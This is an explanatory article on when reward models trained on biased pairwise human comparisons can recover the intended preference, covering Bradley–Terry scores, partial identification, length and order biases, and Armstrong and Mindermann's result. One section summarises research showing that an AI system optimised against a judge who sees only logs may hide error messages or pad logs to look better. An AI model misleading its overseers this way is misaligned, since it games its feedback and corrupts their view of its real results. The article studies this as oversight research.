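# When an intended preference can be identified from biased pairwise comparisons

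## How comparisons are modelled and what identification means

Companies that build language models train them partly on human annotators' judgements about which of two responses to the same request, or prompt, is better. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company first uses these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. It then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

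The *intended preference* is the ranking of responses that the designer wants to learn, for instance one that places correct answers above incorrect ones. *Annotator bias* is any systematic influence on annotators' choices that is not part of that ranking, such as a liking for longer answers or for whichever answer came first on the screen. A reward model learns from both together. Identification concerns whether the two could be separated given unlimited comparisons. Economists met the same kind of problem more than a century ago, when they tried to tell supply curves from demand curves.

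### From choices to scores

Most people can say which of two poems they prefer, but few could write either, which is the main reason for collecting comparisons. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes the ways of collecting them. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one response. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let people declare a tie. Contracted annotators also work from detailed written instructions that outsiders normally don't see. Whatever the scale, almost every developer then reduces each judgement to a chosen response and a rejected one, so slight and strong preferences are recorded in the same way.

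The standard model for such records is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each response A has a score r(A), and

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice and taking logarithms gives the log-odds form:

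log of [P(A chosen over B) / P(B chosen over A)] = r(A) − r(B).

How often annotators choose one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, they choose each response half the time. They choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, r. Engineers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each record is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the score difference into a probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Because the network takes text as input, it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

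### Identification and estimation error

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, starts from everything one could learn from unlimited data of the kind available. A quantity is *identified* if, given the model, that knowledge determines it uniquely. Two values of the quantity are *observationally equivalent* if both are compatible with the same knowledge, so the quantity is not identified if even one pair of different values is observationally equivalent.

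In the middle case, *partial identification*, the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only the share of each household's budget spent on food. If the average is 30%, the average share spent on clothing lies between 0 and 70%. Interviewing more households about food will not narrow that range.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what unlimited comparison data would determine. Among the records that compare A with B for a given prompt, the fraction in which A won approaches the true probability that annotators choose A over B as the number of records grows. Unlimited data therefore determine one such probability for every pair that annotators actually compare. Anything else, including scores, has to be derived from those probabilities plus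 assumptions.

Estimation error is a separate problem, and more data reduces it. If the true gap between two responses is 1, an estimate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.23, and one from 10,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.023. Each hundredfold increase in data reduces the standard error by a factor of ten. But more data can't distinguish between two observationally equivalent explanations, since both predict the new data equally well. This is why Lewbel treats identification as logically prior to estimation. Lewbel also stresses that identification always needs a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data arose. This is true even for a randomised experiment, and it will matter a good deal when the data come from annotators.

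### What unbiased comparisons determine

Even if annotators have no bias and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 20 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, and therefore the choice probabilities too. Scores of 5 and 4 fit the data as well as scores of −15 and −16, so a win doesn't show whether the winning response was good.

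*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that the amount added to the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. It also proves that these shifts don't change which policy maximises the reward under the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general test, under which an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same output in the intended use. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identifiability with a similar tolerance, requiring only that an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons suffice to infer a reward function with the same behavioural consequences as the true one.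 Whether the constant matters therefore depends on the use. Someone choosing the best of five answers to one prompt can ignore it, but someone looking for the prompts that a model answers worst cannot, because that requires comparing scores across prompts.

The comparisons must also connect all the responses. In the comparison graph, each response is a dot, and a line joins any two that annotators compare. Fang and colleagues explain that the scores are identified up to one common constant when this graph is connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs joins any two responses. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the data determine r(A) − r(B) and r(C) − r(D) but do not determine r(A) − r(C), because raising the scores of C and D by the same amount leaves both known differences unchanged. If they also compare B with C, r(A) − r(C) is the sum of two known differences.

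When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, no comparison connects one prompt to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the mathematics doesn't require this restriction. If one function scores all prompt–response pairs, annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. Even without such comparisons, a shared function connects prompts, because what the network learns about clarity on one prompt affects its scores on another. The extent of this effect depends on the assumed function. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, cautions that learned scores are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

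Estimating scores from a finite sample requires a stricter condition. If one response wins all ten of its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its score goes up, so the best-fitting score is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that a finite and unique estimate exists only if, however one splits the responses into two groups, each group has a member that beat some member of the other. Collecting more comparisons will usually satisfy this condition, because a response with a 5% chance of losing eventually loses. If the graph is disconnected, though, the added comparisons must include new pairs.

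Connection also comes in degrees. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that is small when two scoring functions can differ a lot on the responses of interest while differing little on the compared pairs. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The two datasets that concentrate on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had connectivity of 3.3 and 0.85 ten-thousandths, and training on them gave accuracies of 74% and 75% respectively. Training on SHP, with connectivity of 15.1 ten-thousandths, gave 78%. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% despite its lower connectivity of 9.0 ten-thousandths, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to larger score gaps. Four datasets are too few to establish much, but the measure does seem to reflect whether the training comparisons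 are relevant to the test.

### Why noise carries information

Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent annotators are less informative than noisy ones for learning how strong a preference is. If annotators always choose the response with the higher score, scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same choices as scores of 0, 1 and 50, so even unlimited data identify only the order of the responses. If choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the two sets of scores produce different frequencies. The top response beats the middle one 73% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second.

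The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. A system might have to choose between a certain middling result and a coin flip between the worst and the best. If the three results score 0, 1 and 2, both options have the same average, but if they score 0, 1 and 50, the coin flip is far better. Skalse and colleagues, who study agents that act over many steps, find that noiseless comparisons are therefore too ambiguous to guarantee an optimal policy in environments that involve chance.

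The extra information comes entirely from the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and C beats D 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the gaps are 1 and 2, so the second preference is twice as strong as the first. Now suppose that annotators click at random a fifth of the time and follow Bradley–Terry otherwise. The same frequencies then imply gaps of about 1.3 and 3.7, and the second preference is nearly three times as strong. Even when the assumed shape is right, the unit is a convention. Doubling both the gaps and the noise predicts the same choices, so if the level of noise is unknown, the scores are identified only up to scale, in Lewbel's term. Recovering the order requires only that the better response wins more than half the time. Skalse and colleagues say that their result relies very heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. For human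 annotators, the form of the noise isn't known in advance.

### When no set of scores fits

So far we have assumed that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Pukdee and colleagues drop this assumption and ask which choice probabilities can be reproduced by some set of scores. Their condition is that each response must have a positive number h such that, for every compared pair, the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B). The score is then the logarithm of h. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If the odds of choosing A over B and B over C are both about 2.7 to 1, the odds of choosing A over C must be about 7.4 to 1.

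They also describe a way to produce data that automatically meets the condition. For each prompt, the chosen response is drawn from one pool and the rejected response is drawn independently from another. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of how common it is in the first pool relative to the second. Conversely, any choice probabilities that fit the model could have come from two independent draws, but the actual data may have arisen in some other way. So when developers create the better response by editing the worse one, the dependence between the two is a reason to suspect a poor fit but doesn't prove one.

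When the condition fails, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores give the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often annotators compare each pair. The divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. Statisticians call the closest model a projection.

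Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If the same annotators almost never compare C with A, the best-fitting model scores A well above C and predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever a Bradley–Terry model cannot capture the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the designers sampled for comparison.

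Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection in a simulation with 16 items. They distorted a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no scores could fit them, but kept the nearest model the same. They then trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The learned scores kept approaching the nearest model's scores on both the clean and the distorted data. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the clean data, but only to 6.6 on the distorted data. Sampling error shrank in both cases, and most of the error left on the distorted data arose because the model could not fit the distorted probabilities.

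### Three responses and their lengths

A perfect fit is not evidence that annotators are unbiased. For example, three responses to one prompt might be 100, 200 and 300 words long, and with unlimited comparisons the Bradley–Terry model might fit exactly, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Longer responses win more often, but the designer can't tell from the fit whether this is because they are better or because annotators favour length.

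Pick any number t. Suppose that the quality of each response is (1 − t) times its observed score, and that annotators add a length bias of t for every hundred words. Each length in hundreds of words is the observed score plus one, so the total is

(1 − t) × score + t × (score + 1) = score + t.

The t at the end is the same for all three responses, so it cancels from every gap.

| t | Quality (100, 200, 300 words) | Length bias | Total |
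| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0, 2, 4 | −1, −2, −3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, −1, −2 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |

Every row gives the 300-word response a 73% chance of beating the 200-word one and an 88% chance of beating the 100-word one. At t = 0, annotators care only about quality. At t = 1, the responses are equally good, and annotators' preference for length fully explains the win rates. At t = 2, the longer responses are worse, but annotators like length enough to choose them more often anyway. At t = −1, annotators dislike length, so the longer responses are better relative to the shorter ones than their win rates suggest.

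Strictly speaking, quality here is partially identified. If the bias is a fixed amount per hundred words, the 200-word response is always midway in quality between the other two, so it cannot be the single best. The data rule out little else. Outside knowledge can shrink the set of possible qualities. For example, a designer who knew that t lay between 0 and 0.5 could conclude that the longest response is the best, but not by how much.

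The freedom in this example does not depend on length and score rising together. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state the general version in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Suppose each response has its own quality θ and a fixed measured feature x, such as length, that adds c × x to its score. Then replacing θ by θ + δx and c by c − δ leaves every choice probability unchanged, for any δ. They checked this on 48 sets of responses with language models as the judges. Changing c and refitting the qualities did not lower the likelihood, to four decimal places, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. The algebra almost guarantees this result, so the check is useful mainly for showing that a bigger dataset does not help.

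Software will still report a value for c. Xu and colleagues show where that value comes from in the Bayesian version of the model, which assumes from the start that quality is unrelated to length. Applied to the three responses above, with a prior variance of 1 on quality and their weak prior on the bias, their formula gives t ≈ 0.95. It attributes almost the whole difference to length, and would do so even if the long answer was better.

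### Who decides what is intended

Calling t a length *bias* assumes that length is not part of what people want, but sometimes it is. Xu and colleagues report cases of both kinds. LLMBar is a test set that includes pairs built so that the worse answer looks more attractive. On one such subset, correcting a language-model judge for length and formatting raised its agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality ratings, a length correction reduced the share of the truly best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. These figures are not directly comparable because the two corrections used different methods (the first used the human verdicts to set its size). The cases also differ in the standard of judgement, since the human ratings favoured length in SummEval but not in the LLMBar subset. The judges' choices alone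 could not have revealed this difference.

Those ratings count as the truth because the researchers chose to treat them that way. The developer of a commercial reward model makes the corresponding choice in its instructions to annotators and in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Lambert lists questions this role raises, including whose preferences should count and whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. Lambert adds that outsiders cannot check how well the resulting models match the instructions because the companies keep the process closed. These questions are not about probability distributions, so two developers could agree on every choice probability in a dataset and still disagree about whether thoroughness deserves credit, for example because one is building a legal research tool and the other a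 voice assistant.

Suppose the developer decides that two answers with the same content deserve the same rank, whatever their length. In the example, t is then the number of points that annotators add per hundred words when the content stays the same. This decision defines t but does not determine its value. The three responses differ in content as well as length, so their comparisons still fit every row of the table.

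## A single judge whose bias has an unknown form

In the length example the designer at least knew the form of the bias, a fixed number of points per hundred words, but usually nobody does. The same annotator might favour confident wording on medical questions, dislike lists in poems and misread code. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, we can learn nothing about such a person's preferences from behaviour alone.

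### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* p represents how the person pursues it, including their skill, mistakes and biases. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

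Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data about it wouldn't identify the reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity either, although it does remove some others about rewards.

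Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, however an AI system acts under this ambiguity, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the system must choose between two actions. At worst, it chooses an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss in that case to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

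### The same result for comparisons

If annotators compare enough pairs to connect all the responses, unlimited data determine a score s for each response, up to a constant. This score is the sum s = r + b, where r is the score under the intended preference and b is the bias. For any r, setting b = s − r gives the same s, and therefore the same choice probabilities.

Suppose a judge chooses B over A 73% of the time and C over B 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the observed scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. Here are four of the explanations that fit:

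| Explanation | r for A, B, C | b for A, B, C | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge has no bias | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | C |
| The judge's choices are all bias | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | None |
| The judge reverses the intended preference | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 2, 6 | A |
| The judge underrates B and overrates C | 0, 4, 2 | 0, −3, 1 | B |

Unlike in the length example, the middle response can be the single best here, because nothing connects the bias on one response to the bias on another. Adding responses doesn't help, because with n responses the data determine only n − 1 gaps in s, while r and b together have 2(n − 1). Identifying r therefore requires a restriction on b that comes from outside the data.

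### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Three degenerate pairs fit any policy:

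- **Full rationality.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Perfect anti-rationality.** The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- **An empty reward.** The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner simply outputs the policy.

The first three rows of the table are the equivalents for comparisons.

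The degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair. A short instruction that applies p to R produces the policy from any compatible pair, including the true one, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines. If the simplest pair took 1,000,000 bits, the instruction took 50 and the extra lines took 100, a degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,150 bits. The exact numbers depend on the programming language. Because one could rig a language to give the true pair a one-character name, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that express these basic operations briefly.

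That leaves open whether the true pair is much more complex than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. A realistic account of human bias would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers have more influence on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and nobody has found a simple rule for making them. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a very long explanation could still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour.

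The result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then applies p. The two minus signs add very little code, so even if the true pair were the simplest of all, a pair with exactly opposite preferences would be almost as simple. If the difference were two bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would make the true pair only four times as probable as the reversed one. In another programming language, the reversed pair might be shorter.

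*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post that restates the argument, explains why this matters more for preferences than for physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires makes the same predictions as general relativity, so choosing it by mistake would do no harm. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still give an AI system very different goals. In a commenter's example, one account treats a person's coffee drinking as a mistake, so the system should help them drink less. Another treats their avoidance of heroin as a mistake, because they would want it once they had tried it.

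### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can deduce from behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

One of their suggestions is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Alice holds a very strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, and want the money. Or she may have inferred from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. These explanations give her opposite rewards and the same action, but they involve different reasoning. If Alice were a program, we could read her code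 to see which reasoning she used, provided that the variable names meant what they seemed to mean. An annotator's written reasons might help in a similar way, provided that they also meant what they seemed to mean.

Normative assumptions vary in strength. Suppose the designer assumes that the judge chooses the better response more than half the time in every pair. The ranking in the example must then be C, B, A. But this assumption rules out any bias strong enough to reverse a pair, which is the kind that designers most want to detect. A weaker assumption is that the judge favours the better response in at least two of the three pairs. Three strict rankings then remain possible: C, B, A; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The designer can conclude that A is not the best response but can't tell whether B or C is.

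Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some alternatives to relying on simplicity alone. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the pair with the empty reward, because that pair runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

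The objection is right that a prior would do much better if it included facts about people, such as that they rarely want false medical advice. But such a prior is itself a normative assumption. A designer who starts out believing that an unbiased judge is nine times as likely as a reversed one will still believe it after a million comparisons.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grids where some squares carried rewards. They then measured how much true reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the reward the network had inferred.

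They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar grids. This isn't enough to identify the reward, because someone who maximises r and someone who minimises −r behave identically in every grid. So they tried adding each of two further assumptions. One was that people are close to optimal, so they trained the network on simulated optimal agents before training it on anyone else's behaviour. The other was that some rewards are known, so they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids.

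On average across 12 kinds of simulated person, the version with known rewards obtained 90% of the maximum and the version that started from optimal agents obtained 86%. Networks that assumed perfect rationality obtained 67%, and those that assumed noisy rationality obtained 80%. The learned planner obtained 3% when it had neither known rewards nor the optimal starting point.

When the simulated people had no bias, that last network predicted 72% of their actions in grids with rearranged walls, against 64% for the network that started from optimal agents. Yet the reward it inferred was worth 3% of the maximum, against 89% for the other. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the network that inferred the much worse reward.

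Shah and colleagues also found that using a neural network as the planner worsened the results. For people without bias, an exact planner obtained 98%, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. Better networks might close this gap, but they would still need the extra assumptions.

For annotators, a question whose answers the designer can already score, such as an arithmetic problem, is the equivalent of a grid with known rewards. The designer can calculate the annotator's bias on that question as s − r. Using the result to correct judgments of essays, say, assumes that the bias is the same for essays as for arithmetic. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people may well have different biases for different tasks.

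### A judge who sees only part of what happened

A designer who knows how the judge is biased can infer much more about the preference. The bias can even reveal a preference that rational behavior would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, showing which reward they prefer.

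Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a judge with incomplete information. An AI system installs software, and the judge sees only a log. The judge's belief is a probability for each sequence of events that might have produced the log. The judge scores the log by the average value of those sequences, weighted by probability, and chooses between logs according to the Bradley–Terry model.

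An ordinary reward model trained on these choices learns how good each log looks. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that scores highest under such a model is not truly optimal, it has at least one of two faults compared with an optimal policy. It makes the judge overestimate its results more, for example by hiding error messages, or it sacrifices real value to make the judge underestimate them less, for example by filling the log with unwanted detail.

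Now suppose that the designer knows the judge's beliefs exactly. Collect them in a matrix B, with one row per log, and let G be the list of true values of the sequences. Unlimited comparisons determine the product B·G, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines G up to a constant and any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B contains every change to the values that averages to zero under the judge's belief for every log. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a sequence, so im Γ contains only changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. A change goes undetected only if it is in both sets.

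In one of their examples, the judge's scores determine every value. The system installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log is the same as if the system had stopped after Python. Suppose the judge considers the two equally likely and gives the log a score of 3.5. Other logs, each with only one possible explanation, determine the value of stopping, say 1. Then 3.5 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × G(installed), where G(installed) is the value of installing NumPy, so G(installed) must be 6.

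In another example, some ambiguity remains even with a perfect model of the judge. The system can install a program normally or with error messages switched off, and a successful installation produces the same log either way. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the messages were off. Raising the value of success with messages off by 4 and lowering the value of ordinary success by 1 leaves the average value of a successful log unchanged, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The designer could therefore wrongly infer that switching off error messages is desirable. The same problem arises when an annotator cannot distinguish real references from invented ones.

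Nobody could write down a real annotator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead model beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knows that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

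Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. The designer's model must be able to represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows, but it need not match the true model exactly. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

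### When the model of the judge is slightly wrong

In the NumPy example, suppose the designer thinks the judge gives the silent installation a probability of 40%, when the true figure is 50%. The designer then infers a value of 7.25 instead of 6. If the judge's true probability were only 5%, the log's score would be 1.25, and a designer who assumed 4% would also infer 7.25. An error of one percentage point would then distort the inferred value as much as an error of ten points did in the first case, because the log would contain so little information about the silent installation.

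Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionately small errors in the values. The multiplier can be large, as in the 5% case. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also treats errors in modelled beliefs as a term in the reward estimate separate from sampling error.

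Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about observers who infer rewards from a person's actions over many steps. A common model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to take better actions. Assuming the wrong level of noise only rescales the inferred reward, as it does Bradley–Terry scores, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same rescaling for a similar model. Skalse and Abate prove that no other kind of error always preserves the full ranking. An observer who needs only the best policies can tolerate any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely.

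They also find that a tiny error in the discount factor, which sets how much less future rewards count, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Some changes to a reward, however large, have no effect on behaviour at one discount factor, so the observer cannot rule them out, but they do affect behaviour at a slightly different one. This result doesn't carry over directly to comparisons of finished responses, which involve no discounting.

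Another of Skalse and Abate's results does have a counterpart for comparisons. Under any continuous model of behaviour, including the noisily rational one, a small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If A beats B 50.5% of the time, an error of one percentage point can reverse their inferred order. At 73%, the same error changes the inferred gap between them by only about 0.05. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely, but near-ties are plausible in comparisons. Getting a near-tie wrong matters little if the responses are about equally good, but it can matter a lot if a bias has cancelled out a real difference in quality.

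Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct a worst case in which behaviour differs very slightly from the assumed model but the inferred reward is badly wrong, though it requires the difference to fall on exactly the actions in the dataset. They prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Skalse and Abate object that this condition is opaque and that the paper doesn't establish whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

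In a single Bradley–Terry comparison, an unmodelled bias that shifts the log-odds by 0.2 shifts the inferred gap by 0.2. A designer who knew that every bias was this small could safely ignore it in most pairs. But Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward is identifiable, and with an unrestricted bias it isn't, so the designer must find out the size of the bias in some other way, such as by experiment.

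## A known bias that can be varied by experiment

Some biases have a known cause that the designer can control. The simplest example is presentation order, which can sway annotators regardless of what the responses say. A designer can show the same pair in both orders and see how the choices change.

### Swapping the order

Let q be the log-odds of choosing A over B without any order effect, and let g be the amount that a response gains by coming first. The log-odds of choosing A are then q + g when A comes first and q − g when it comes second. Suppose annotators choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. These percentages correspond to log-odds of 0.85 and 0, so

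q = (0.85 + 0) / 2 = 0.42 and g = (0.85 − 0) / 2 = 0.42.

With log-odds of 0.42, annotators would choose A about 60% of the time if order had no effect. If A had always come first, the data would determine only the sum of the preference and the order effect, 0.85.

*DIAL* (2026), which proposes a way to correct language models that act as judges, traces order effects in Bradley–Terry models to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. It notes that identification then depends on the design of the comparisons. For instance, if the order effect g is the same for every pair, no pair has to appear in both orders. The designer can show A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3g.

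If the order effect differs between pairs, this shortcut fails, because the sum no longer determines any one of the three effects. Showing every pair in both orders still works, since each pair then gives two equations for its own q and g. But even this assumes that A gains as much from coming first as B does. Suppose that A is long and gains 0.85 by coming first, because tired annotators never reach the other response, while B is short and gains nothing. If the two are equally good, annotators will choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Those are the frequencies in the example, so the corrected preference of 60% would be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the data.

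Many evaluators skip the algebra and average the two percentages. In the example this also gives 60%, but averaging is inaccurate when the order effect is strong. If q = 1 and g = 2, the judge chooses A 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other. The average is 61%, but without the order effect the judge would choose A 73% of the time. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for responses of nearly equal quality, averaging shrinks the log-odds by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. If a judge picks the first 90% of the time, D = 0.8 and averaging leaves only about 36% of the true log-odds.

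Averaging doesn't change which response comes out ahead, but it makes a judge with a strong order effect look indifferent to quality. Liu and colleagues reanalysed four datasets of choices by language models, which developers often use in place of human annotators. Adding an order term for each judge reduced log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14% to 23% on choices held back from training. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test prompts, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, in line with human votes.

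The correction requires a record of which response came first. The usual data format for training reward models, with one chosen and one rejected response, leaves this out.

### Order effects in people and in model judges

In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) estimated a separate order effect for each human annotator. They modeled each annotator's answer as the difference between two scores shared by all annotators, plus a constant for that annotator's bias toward the left or right item, plus noise. They assumed that most of these constants are zero and searched for the exceptions. To limit false positives, they added a dummy copy of each constant to the selection procedure and used the number of dummies selected to estimate what share of the real selections were mistakes, aiming for at most 10%.

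In one dataset, 94 volunteers judged which of two photographed people was older, and the method flagged 17 of them. One had chosen the left photograph all 63 times, and another had chosen the right one 270 times out of 360. The corrected ranking was closer to the true ages. The method also flagged 36 of 340 people who compared universities, but only 6 of 346 who compared the difficulty of texts. The text annotators gave only about 23 answers each, against about 149 in the age study, so the method may have missed some biased annotators. In a fourth dataset, on image quality, many of the flagged annotators had clicked left every time. The researchers found that the website selected the left button by default.

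Counting left-side choices would not have been enough to identify biased annotators. Two of the text annotators each chose the left side six times out of six, but only one was flagged. That annotator agreed with the overall ranking three times, while the other agreed five times. This reasoning depends on the shared scores, so someone with unusual tastes whose favourites happened to appear on the left would also look biased. Random ordering makes that coincidence unlikely over hundreds of answers, but not over six.

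A person shown the same pair in both orders may remember their first judgement. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not test its human annotators this way for that reason. Showing each order to a different random group would avoid the problem, but it would identify only the average effect of order, not each person's. Existing datasets often can't be used to measure order bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined three datasets of human choices and labelled the responses A and B at random. After such relabelling, people's choices will divide about evenly between A and B whatever their order bias was.

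Model judges have no memory of earlier requests, so they are easier to test. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the responses reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts across four judges that had to pick a winner. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how often each of 21 judges chose the first response. These rates differed from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 19.2 points, for Qwen 3 8B.

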